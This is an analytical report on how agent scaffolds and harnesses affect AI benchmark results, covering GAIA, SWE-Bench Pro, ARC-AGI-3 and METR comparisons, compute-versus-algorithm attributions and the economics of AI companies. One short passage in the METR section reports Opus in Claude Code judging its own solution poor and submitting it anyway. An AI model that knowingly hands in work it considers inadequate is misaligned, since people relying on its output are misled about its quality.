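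*Agent Evaluation Reliability* covers a larger set of HAL results, with 29,923 runs, but leaves out price. Its statistical model predicts whether each run solves its task, and divides the variation among models, scaffolds, tasks, benchmarks and combinations of these. The analysis gives roughly even odds on whether overall performance varies more between models or between scaffolds. Scaffolds have a clearer effect on *which* tasks an agent solves, with an 84% probability that task-by-task results vary more with the scaffold than with the model. An agent given a different scaffold may therefore solve some new tasks, fail some it used to solve, and end up with about the same total. The data are thin in places, such as USACO, a set of programming-contest problems on which only one model ran in both scaffolds.

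### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Leaderboards contain whatever runs somebody has paid for. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, chose the combinations in advance and registered predictions before collecting data. GAIA consists of questions for a general assistant, which has to browse the web, read files and reason over several steps. The experiment used 53 questions from Level 1, the easiest, and 86 from Level 2. Five models attempted every question three times in each of three scaffolds:

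- *ReAct* is the plain loop of acting and observing.
- *Planner-Actor-Rater* has the model play three roles, one that plans, one that uses the tools and one that judges whether the answer is good enough.
- *Planner-then-executor* has the model write a full plan without tools and then carry it out from a fresh prompt.

Of 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished. A connection error with Anthropic's service kept 314 of the rest from finishing, all of which used Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold ranges from 4 to 23 points if these runs count as failures, and from 3 to 28 points if they are left out.

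At Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, a gap of 28 points. Counting the runs spoiled by the error as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The true gap is probably somewhere in between. The error tended to occur after the test software had cut earlier web addresses out of a long history, so the spoiled runs were probably harder than average, and excluding them inflates the planning scaffolds' scores.

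Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold. Excluding the spoiled runs, the Claude models fit this prediction at Level 1, where the gaps are 25 points for Haiku 4.5, 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus. At Level 2 the gaps are 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model has the largest gap. The data fit two possible explanations for the difference between levels. Opus may have had little room to vary at Level 1, where it scored above 80% in every scaffold, or a poor scaffold may waste more of a strong model's ability when the questions are hard.

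But the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had no text editor and a web browser that the model had to operate itself, while the two planning scaffolds had a text editor and web search. Any comparison with ReAct therefore mixes the effects of the loop and the tools. The table shows the gaps in percentage points, excluding the spoiled runs, first for all three scaffolds and then for only the two with the same tools.

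| Model | Level 1, all three | Level 1, same tools | Level 2, all three | Level 2, same tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 26.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.4 | 0.5 | 22.1 | 3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 27.9 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 5.7 | 1.3 | 16.7 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 4.3 |

With the same tools, the gap for Opus at Level 2 shrinks from 28 points to about 1. The failed prediction fits this comparison better, at least within the Claude family, because only Haiku, the weakest model, still depends heavily on the scaffold. Apart from Haiku's gaps, only Gemini's Level 2 gap is too large to attribute to chance.

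The models also ran with reasoning switched off, so they didn't work through a problem privately before answering. Starace had planned to leave it on, but its cost varied unpredictably in early trials. A planning step lets a model think before it acts, so a model that already reasons first may gain less from one. The large gaps between ReAct and the planning scaffolds could therefore be smaller in ordinary use.

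Scaffolds also affected how many tool calls the models made. At Level 2, models averaged 22 per question with ReAct, 9 with Planner-Actor-Rater and 6 with Planner-then-executor. Gemini with Planner-then-executor was the most accurate combination at that level and the cheapest, at 23 cents per correct answer. Sonnet with Planner-Actor-Rater cost more than five times as much.

### Commercial coding scaffolds against simple loops

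In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, checked whether Claude Code and Codex beat a plain loop, as one would expect given how much effort companies have put into them. It ran the test because it mostly uses plain scaffolds and readers suspected that these held the models back. METR measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes 50% of the time.

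It compared Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5. Triframe is a scaffold in which one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several others propose actions, and further copies rate the proposals. It then used a bootstrap, redrawing the results at random many times and recalculating the time horizon each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

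Raising Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million barely changed its result. Some of the failures came from running the products unsupervised, whereas people usually check on them as they work. GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help to a user who didn't exist. In one run, Opus in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan, identified its solution as poor at the last step, and submitted it anyway.

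The bootstrap could easily miss a moderate advantage, so the result doesn't show that the scaffolds are equally good. GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, might also have done better in Codex. In METR's preliminary measurements, Opus did better with ReAct than with Triframe, while GPT-5 did better with Triframe, so each product was compared with the stronger plain scaffold for its model.

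A newer experiment can detect smaller differences. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired a widely used programming benchmark and ran three models on all 642 tasks in each of three scaffolds. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files and have no such time limit. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

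| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The choice of model accounted for 2.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, about nine times the 0.3% accounted for by the choice of scaffold. Nearly all the variation came from the difficulty of the tasks and differences between individual runs.

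Token use varied more than accuracy. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, where it solved only slightly fewer tasks. This helps reconcile the experiment with the regression by Gundlach and colleagues, in which a scaffold gets credit for reaching the same accuracy at lower cost.

The benchmark is nearly too easy for two of the three models, so changing the scaffold can't raise their scores much. But even on the 51 hardest tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 in every scaffold. Inkling, the weakest model, solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

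Results for older models are consistent with the idea that weaker models need more help from the scaffold. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, collects published SWE-bench results. GPT-4o's scores range from 23.2% to 38.8% across scaffolds, while those of Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%. With Opus 4.5, mini-swe-agent, which has roughly 100 lines of code, scored within a point of OpenHands, a much larger system. Different teams produced these scores under different conditions, and some of the Opus range may come from differences between the two models. The scores still fit Greenblatt's expectation that training will replace elaborate scaffolds.

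In one contrary case that Zhang and colleagues collected, Grok 4 gained 14 to 16 points on SWE-bench Verified when it moved from SWE-agent to a scaffold built by its own developer, xAI. SWE-agent works well with other models, so the gain is hard to attribute to replacing a broken scaffold. Public comparisons like this one change many parts of the scaffold at once, so it is impossible to tell which part helped Grok.

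### Lost memory in ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 places an agent in unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so it has to work out the goal and how to reach it by experiment. The agent's score is higher when it needs fewer actions relative to people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested all models in the same minimal harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% officially and 13.3% on the 25 public games.

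OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part, so the model began to lose its record of the moves.

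OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old text. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many output tokens, so the gain can't be explained by more computation to think with. But OpenAI was testing its own product on games that anyone can see, so the result needed an outside check.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, compares two scaffolds for a newer model on unpublished games. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

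| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (thousands of US dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of US dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 50 | 23 |

The Provider Adapter gave higher scores at lower cost than the Standard harness in every row. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points more with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. Effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none with the Provider Adapter, where every score was close to the limit.

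Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. Perhaps a model without private reasoning writes more of its thinking in its visible notes, which this harness preserves. That would fit with lost memory causing the low scores, but nobody has tested it.

ARC Prize will continue to report both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under identical conditions. It gives a model all the information it needs to solve a game and lets it decide what to write down, which ARC Prize thinks should be enough for a future artificial general intelligence. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it.

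Gains from a scaffold are easy to mistake for gains from a model. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which the outlet had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both models used the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

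### Removing a handicap and adding an ability

A scaffold *handicaps* a model when it blocks something the model can already do. For example, the original ARC-AGI-3 harness deleted the earlier reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to build on. A scaffold *adds an ability* when it supplies something the model lacks, such as a way to run code. Most competition between established coding scaffolds involves neither, because their developers are refining the prompts, the division of roles or the file-editing tools of a system that already has a memory and enough tools for the job.

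The difference between removing a handicap and adding a refinement explains most of the pattern in the results. A handicap like lost memory affects every step of a long task, because the agent can't build on what it learned a few moves earlier. Removing it can therefore multiply the score, but only once. A refinement helps in the fewer cases where a working agent would still have gone wrong, and a strong model catches some of those mistakes without it.

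New abilities can also have large effects, but the clearest examples on ARC-AGI-3 combine them with better memory. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict where patrols would move, then checked the predictions against the game. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the performance of the model and its tools together.

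NVIDIA built an agent system called AVO, which gives a model tools for writing and running code, a lasting memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck. With Claude Opus 5, AVO scored 100% on the public games. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports 30.16% for the same model at high reasoning effort. NVIDIA warns against crediting AVO with the difference, because the reasoning setting and test conditions also changed.

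NVIDIA's second comparison, with another research harness called VISTA, is more useful. VISTA ran Opus 5 through Claude Code and also completed all 183 levels of the public games, though AVO needed about 12% fewer actions. The gap between these two quite different systems was therefore small compared with the gap between either one and the minimal harness.

A simpler scaffold sometimes performs better. Zhang and colleagues list a case from Vercel, a web-hosting company, in which cutting an agent's tools from 15 to 2 raised its success rate from 80% to 100%. In Starace's experiment, Haiku solved 46% of Level 1 questions in the plain loop but only 23% when it had to write a complete plan first. A plan made before the model has looked anything up may be wrong, and a weak model may follow it anyway.

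The distinction is useful only if people can apply it before they see the scores. Sometimes they can, because anyone can check whether a harness deletes reasoning or withholds a tool that the task requires. The distinction helps less with Inkling, which lost about 6 to 8 points in Pi, even though that scaffold worked well for GLM-5.3.

### Effects on model rankings

Gundlach and colleagues found that changing the scaffold often changes how models rank, so results from one scaffold may not show which model is best with another. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The chance that a randomly chosen pair of models keeps its order is $(1+\tau)/2$. On GAIA, $\tau$ between the general and specialist scaffolds was 0.17, so a pair kept its order about 58% of the time,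 compared with 50% for unrelated rankings. Rankings on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, were much more stable.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* estimates how closely the model rankings from two randomly chosen scaffolds would match, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The estimates range from 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers. These estimates are rough, and the 95% interval for Online Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

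The high figure for CORE-Bench Hard seems to contradict Gundlach and colleagues, who found a negative correlation on that benchmark between model rankings in Claude Code and in another scaffold. But the Claude Code runs they describe used Claude models, so the correlation is probably based on a few similar models, whose order could easily flip.

In Starace's results, the top-scoring model at Level 2 depended on the scaffold. With the spoiled runs left out, GPT-5.5 led with ReAct (76%), Opus with Planner-Actor-Rater (84%) and Gemini with Planner-then-executor (86%). A developer who had tried only one scaffold could have named any of the three as the best model, though some of these leads were within the margin of error.

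Smaller studies exaggerate the problem. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold changed GPT-4o's score by up to 26.7 points. GPT-4o tied with Claude Haiku 4.5 in one scaffold, tied with the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 in another, and came last in a third. But each model was tested on only 15 tasks per scaffold, so 26.7 points is a difference of four tasks, and a different result on one task could break a tie.

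Starace cites a study by Franck Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds and more than 70 model configurations, in which changing the scaffold made agents' scores hard to predict but left their ranking stable. In the experiment by Dan and colleagues, Inkling came last in every scaffold, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, which were never more than about two points apart, swapped places in the Pi scaffold. Rankings seem to hold when models are far apart and to change among close competitors, which people most want to compare.

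Adding more tasks to a benchmark doesn't solve this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* calculates the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark as

$$\frac{\sigma_M^2}{\sigma_M^2 + \dfrac{\sigma_{IM}^2}{n_i} + \dfrac{\sigma_{MA}^2}{n_a} + \dfrac{\sigma_e^2}{n_i n_a}}$$

Here $\sigma_M^2$ is the variance due to lasting differences between models, $\sigma_{IM}^2$ the variance due to some models suiting some tasks, $\sigma_{MA}^2$ the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds, and $\sigma_e^2$ the remaining variance. The benchmark has $n_i$ tasks and tests each model in $n_a$ scaffolds. As the number of tasks grows, the terms divided by $n_i$ approach zero, but $\sigma_{MA}^2/n_a$ stays the same. On Online Mind2Web, an infinite number of similar tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153. Testing every model in more scaffolds would help but cost more.

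The same leaderboards rank complete systems with high reliability, between 0.935 and 0.994, because the measurement then includes how well each model fits its scaffold. A team can use such a ranking with some confidence to choose between two finished coding assistants, but if it wants to put a new model into its own scaffold, it should test the model there.

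## How much of the progress since 2023 comes from models rather than scaffolds?

As far as anyone has measured, most of the progress since 2023 comes from models. When testers keep the scaffold fixed and swap in newer models, scores rise by far more than when they replace an adequate scaffold with a good one. Dividing the models' share among training compute, better algorithms and longer reasoning is much harder, because the effect of each depends on the others. Scaffolds may also have contributed in a way these tests don't measure, since developers now train models to work inside them.

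### The frontier since GPT-4

Few benchmarks can track AI progress from 2023 to 2026 on their own, because early models score near zero on the hard ones and later models score near 100% on the easy ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

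| Release | Model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 173.4 |

The last score comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, and the others come from Epoch's data of 1 September 2026. Epoch recalculates the index as results come in, which can change a model's score by about a point.

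Epoch fits one line to the record-setting reasoning models and another to earlier record-setting models. The reasoning line rises 14 points a year, while the earlier line rises 6. The reasoning line reaches about 168 if extended to mid-November 2026, with a 90% prediction interval from roughly 165 to 174. Fable 5.2 is near the top of that range, so it is consistent with the trend.

Reasoning models probably don't explain the whole acceleration. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI dates its start to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Progress in non-reasoning models sped up too. Their record score rose 1.4 points in the 13 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo, then 10 points in the under 11 months from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-4.5. GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points, so the slow first year may partly reflect measurement error.

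But reasoning clearly helped. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3 and released it less than a month later, and R1 scored 6.6 points higher than V3.

The index alone can't show what caused such gains. Epoch's table gives each model's developer and release date, but not its training compute, the scaffold it ran in or how many tokens it used. If testers switched to a better scaffold, any resulting gain would look like an improvement in the model.

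Tests that hold the scaffold fixed are more informative. Epoch ran several models on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, using its standard scaffold and maximum reasoning effort. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) scored below 10%, GPT-5.5 about 75%, and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) 88%. Epoch corrected the problem set in June 2026, so the first and last scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of such a large rise.

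The rise in ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness, from GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, has also continued, with Mowshowitz reporting 79% for Fable 5.2.

### How much of the models' progress is compute?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether companies get ahead through more compute or better methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and fitted

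$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} C + \delta_{\text{period}} + \nu_{\text{company}} + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is the score, corrected for guessing, on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and $C$ is training compute. The period term $\delta$ captures methods that spread through the whole field, $\nu$ captures whatever one company does better than others, and $\varepsilon$ captures what is specific to a single model. The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a model's score from 50% to about 69%.

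Compute accounts for 80–90% of a frontier model's predicted score, but only about a third of the differences in score among the 809 models. Company effects account for 14–18% of those differences, and nearly half of the variation is specific to individual models. The two compute figures are compatible because the first breaks down a single model's score and the second compares models. If every company had used the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences between models, but it would still make up most of each model's score.

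The paper also breaks down the rise in score from 30.2% for Llama 2 70B, the best early model in the data, to 84.6% for GPT-4.5. This is an increase of 2.5 in log-odds (the left side of the equation). The paper estimates that compute contributed +2.9, more than the whole rise, while shared methods contributed +0.7, company methods +0.3 and model-specific factors −1.3 (figures are rounded).

That result depends heavily on the two models at the ends, Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B was behind the frontier, since it came out four months after GPT-4 and scores nearly 13 points lower on the ECI. The 5,000-fold growth in compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 therefore overstates growth at the frontier. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training compute, so the researchers used an outside estimate. If that estimate is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls from 2.9 to 2.1, and the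 odd-looking −1.3 shrinks to −0.5. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without models whose compute figures came from this source, and compute was still the largest factor.

The researchers also left out reasoning models, because they had no data on how much computation those models use while answering. When GPT-4.5 appeared, o1 already scored 5 points higher on the ECI. The 80–90% figure therefore describes the slower of Epoch's two trends. When the researchers added the ten excluded reasoning models, frontier progress depended less on scale, though compute remained the main driver.

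Greenblatt reached nearly the opposite conclusion in May 2025, when he credited most of the previous two years' progress to algorithms. His estimate of algorithmic progress is fairly close to that of Mertens and colleagues, however. They estimate that shared methods made compute 7.5 times as effective between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year, while he guesses 4.5-fold a year, including gains from reinforcement learning and better data. They differ far more about compute. Greenblatt starts from GPT-4 and names GPT-4.5 as perhaps the only later model with a solid tenfold increase in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as if they were extra compute. Scale will look like the main source of progress if the starting point is Llama 2, but algorithms will look much more important if it is GPT-4.

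Algorithms matter most for small models. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach 15% on the exam fell 50-fold. Shared methods and company-specific methods contributed about equally to that drop.

### Gains that depend on each other

*On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a paper by Gundlach and others at MIT FutureTech, found that the most important algorithmic improvements become more valuable as compute grows. Any split between compute and algorithms assumes instead that a better algorithm multiplies the value of compute by the same factor at every scale. Most innovations the researchers tested did give a fixed saving, but together they saved less than tenfold. Two others, whose value grew with compute, accounted for 91% of the efficiency gain when the researchers extrapolated to the compute frontier of 2025. These were the replacement of LSTMs, an older kind of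 neural network, with transformers, the design behind today's language models, and a better division of compute between larger models and more training text.

Both innovations are older than GPT-4, so the 91% doesn't describe progress since 2023, but the problem it exposes applies to any period. Suppose a new algorithm makes compute 2 times as effective in a small training run and 20 times as effective in a run 1,000 times larger. A company that adopts the algorithm and also scales up gains a factor of 20,000. If it switches algorithms first, the algorithm gets credit for a factor of 2 and compute for 10,000. If it scales up first, compute gets credit for 1,000 and the algorithm for 20. The total gain is the same either way, so it can't be used to determine which order is right.

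Reasoning models raise the same difficulty. The philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate how much Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained from reinforcement learning and how much from writing longer chains of reasoning. He compared it with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it produced, read off its score at the older model's token count, and credited the difference between the two models at that point to training. The table gives the gains in percentage points on two mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark (GPQA Diamond).

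| Benchmark | Total gain | From training | From longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

Longer reasoning accounts for between 63% and 92% of the gain, and on MATH it took up to 30 times as many tokens. Anson Ho and Arden Berg had earlier attributed roughly half of the gain to longer reasoning. They switched off the reasoning model's thinking to measure this, but the model still wrote about twice as much as the older one, which Ord's method corrects for.

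But the last column doesn't show what the older model would have gained from 30 times the tokens. Reinforcement learning taught the newer model to use such long chains of reasoning, so without that training much of the gain would probably disappear too. The split also rests on one pair of models from a single company. It is more useful for working out costs, because a developer pays for training once and for longer reasoning every time someone uses the model.

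### Compute-equivalent gain

Comparing a scaffold with a larger training run requires a common unit. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to improve performance as much as an enhancement such as a scaffold does.

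If ten times the compute raises the log-odds of success by $\beta$, and an enhancement raises them by $\Delta$, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent gain} = 10^{\Delta/\beta}$$

Suppose a new scaffold raises a model's score from 50% to 60%. The odds go from 1 to 1.5, so $\Delta = \ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$. Dividing by the slope of 0.79 from the MMLU-Pro regression gives 0.51, so the scaffold raises the score as much as a training run $10^{0.51} \approx 3.3$ times larger would.

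The answer is sensitive to the slope. When Mertens and colleagues looked only at the larger models of major developers, the slope was 0.47, and the same ten-point improvement would be equivalent to about 7 times the compute. The less that extra compute improves performance, the larger an enhancement's compute-equivalent gain, so this gain can grow even if the enhancement itself hasn't improved. The measure doesn't work at all for some abilities, such as reading a private file, because no amount of training can give a model access to it.

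Davidson and colleagues reviewed published results on tool use, prompting methods, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and training on generated data. Most of these enhancements improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a more than twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use an enhancement typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. In 2023 this was a good reason to expect rapid gains from software around the models. But they count fine-tuning a model to use a web browser as an enhancement, which changes both the model and its scaffold. The figures also come from models now far behind the frontier.

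Since then, researchers have applied the same unit mainly to training methods. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. Even after allowing for company and release date, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. Studies of scaffolds have mostly reported accuracy and cost instead, so no one seems to have directly updated the fivefold figure for current models.

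### Do models absorb their scaffolds?

The computer scientist Rich Sutton argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods which exploit growing computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge of a task. For agents, this implies that hand-built scaffolding should lose its value as models improve.

Suppose an engineer notices that a model edits code before reading it, and writes a scaffold that makes it read and plan first. Later, a developer trains a new model by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Attempts that begin with reading and planning succeed more often, so training strengthens the habit, and the new model does it without instructions. The scaffold's rule is then redundant, and can do harm when there is a good reason to proceed differently.

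Step-by-step reasoning has already moved from the prompt into the model. In 2022, users got better answers by adding an instruction to think step by step, and since late 2024 developers have trained reasoning models to do so by default. Coding agents may be going the same way. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes advice from Anthropic that prompts and skills (reusable written instructions) for earlier models are often "too prescriptive" for Fable 5, and that developers should consider removing them. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, noticed that Fable 5 took measurements, added logs and confirmed that a bug was gone before declaring success. He said that Claude Code's prompts contained no instruction to do this. Both statements come from the company that sells the model, but its advice to remove instructions is unlikely to be an attempt to promote its scaffold.

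Greenblatt's low estimate of scaffolding's contribution fits this account, as does the GAIA experiment, where only the weakest Claude model depended heavily on its scaffold once the tools were the same. More surprisingly, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, against 27.6% for Fable 5.1 and 29.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Anthropic says that it ran these models in the same harness, and that Fable 5.2 beat most systems built specifically to control robots. Alex Albert of Anthropic said that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too", but a simulation is limited evidence for that, and some specialised systems are still ahead of Fable 5.2.

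Models can absorb procedures such as planning, checking and deciding when to search, but they still need access to files, a place to store notes and permission to run programs. Scaffolds even seem to be growing in some respects while their instructions shrink. An Anthropic engineer had Fable 5.2 build a prototype operating system from an empty folder, and the model coordinated more than 1,000 agents over eight days. Even if the model decides what each agent does, software still has to start the agents, pass their messages and save their work. This case is close to the exception Greenblatt allowed for AI systems that build scaffolds themselves.

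### Models and scaffolds designed together

A model that no longer needs many instructions may still depend on a particular scaffold, because its developer trained it with that scaffold's tools and memory. The scaffold's design then affects what the model learns, and tests that swap scaffolds after training don't measure that contribution.

Developers also release models and scaffolds together. Vellum, which sells software for building AI applications, reports that Astra keeps notes across context windows in Codex and can search earlier windows, instead of relying on repeated compaction. If results improve after a move to Astra in Codex, the new memory may account for part of the improvement. Launch claims make the two even harder to separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to research in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, and gives its ARC-AGI-3 score as 99.9%,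 which is the Provider Adapter result.

Specialised configuration hasn't disappeared either. OpenAI's Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers, beat the general version on a legal benchmark, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). OpenAI also trained the general model to follow templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents. That training makes hand-built structure more useful, whereas the absorption argument implies it should become less useful.

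Another reply is that old models gain little from new scaffolds. Even in its best published scaffold, GPT-4o scored only about half as high on SWE-bench as Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. OpenAI's memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3's public games, but Astra did better on the unpublished games even in the Standard harness. These results count against the idea that scaffolds alone produced the recent gains, and suggest that an advanced scaffold needs a model skilled enough to use it.

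### Telling absorption from joint design

Absorption predicts that a newer model gains less from a better scaffold than an older one does. Joint design predicts that it gains as much or more. We can measure this by running both models in both scaffolds and calculating

$$I = \big[y(\text{new}, \text{better}) - y(\text{new}, \text{plain})\big] - \big[y(\text{old}, \text{better}) - y(\text{old}, \text{plain})\big]$$

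where $y$ is the score for each pairing of model and scaffold. A negative $I$ favours absorption and a positive one joint design.

ARC-AGI-3 comes close to such a test. Better memory raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 25 points. In the ARC Prize results, the same kind of change raised Astra's score by 36 points at maximum effort. Fable 5.2 gained only 19 points, from 79% to 97.7%, but it could have gained at most 21. In log-odds, which allow for that ceiling, Sol gained 1.4, Astra 3.7 and Fable 2.4. By this measure both newer models gained more than Sol, as joint design predicts. The comparison is rough, because Sol's figures come from different games and log-odds magnify small differences near 100%. The test also concerns memory, and a model can only partly make up for a lack of memory by writing better notes.

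Planning rules and prescribed roles would be a fairer test of whether models absorb what scaffolds do. Researchers could remove them one at a time for several generations of models. If models absorb them, each removal should lower the score less with every generation, until it has no effect or raises the score.

A positive $I$ could also mean that newer models are better at using any good scaffold. Researchers could check for a special fit by running models from two companies in both companies' scaffolds. If each model does relatively better in its own company's scaffold, joint design is the more likely explanation. The evidence so far is mixed. Grok 4 did much better in xAI's scaffold, but METR found no significant advantage for Claude Code or Codex.

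Only developers could run the most direct experiment, because they control the training. A developer would train two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one entirely in its own scaffold and the other in many different ones, and then test both copies in its own scaffold and in one that neither had seen. Under joint design, the first copy should do better than the second in the developer's scaffold and worse in the unfamiliar one, whereas under absorption the two should do about equally well in both.

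## How do money and competition decide what gets built?

Companies pay to train their models, so what they expect to earn affects what they build. Money largely determines how much compute a company can use. It is less clear whether money also determines what models become good at, because in coding, the best-documented case, usable agents came before the large revenue. Economic models suggest that competition makes companies favour speed over safety, but their results depend on the size of the prize and the danger, and nobody has measured either.

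### From revenue to compute

Investors fund an AI company because they expect it to earn more later. The company spends much of the money on compute, and its managers decide how to divide that compute. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) lists three uses: serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and research that makes them safer. All three need the same chips, so a sudden rise in sales can slow research until the extra revenue pays for more capacity.

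Anthropic describes this cycle in its IPO filing. It plans to sell to more businesses, use their feedback to improve its models, and reinvest the revenue in research, staff and compute, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). When the company raised money in May 2026, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the funds would help it serve demand and stay at the research frontier, as quoted in Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*.

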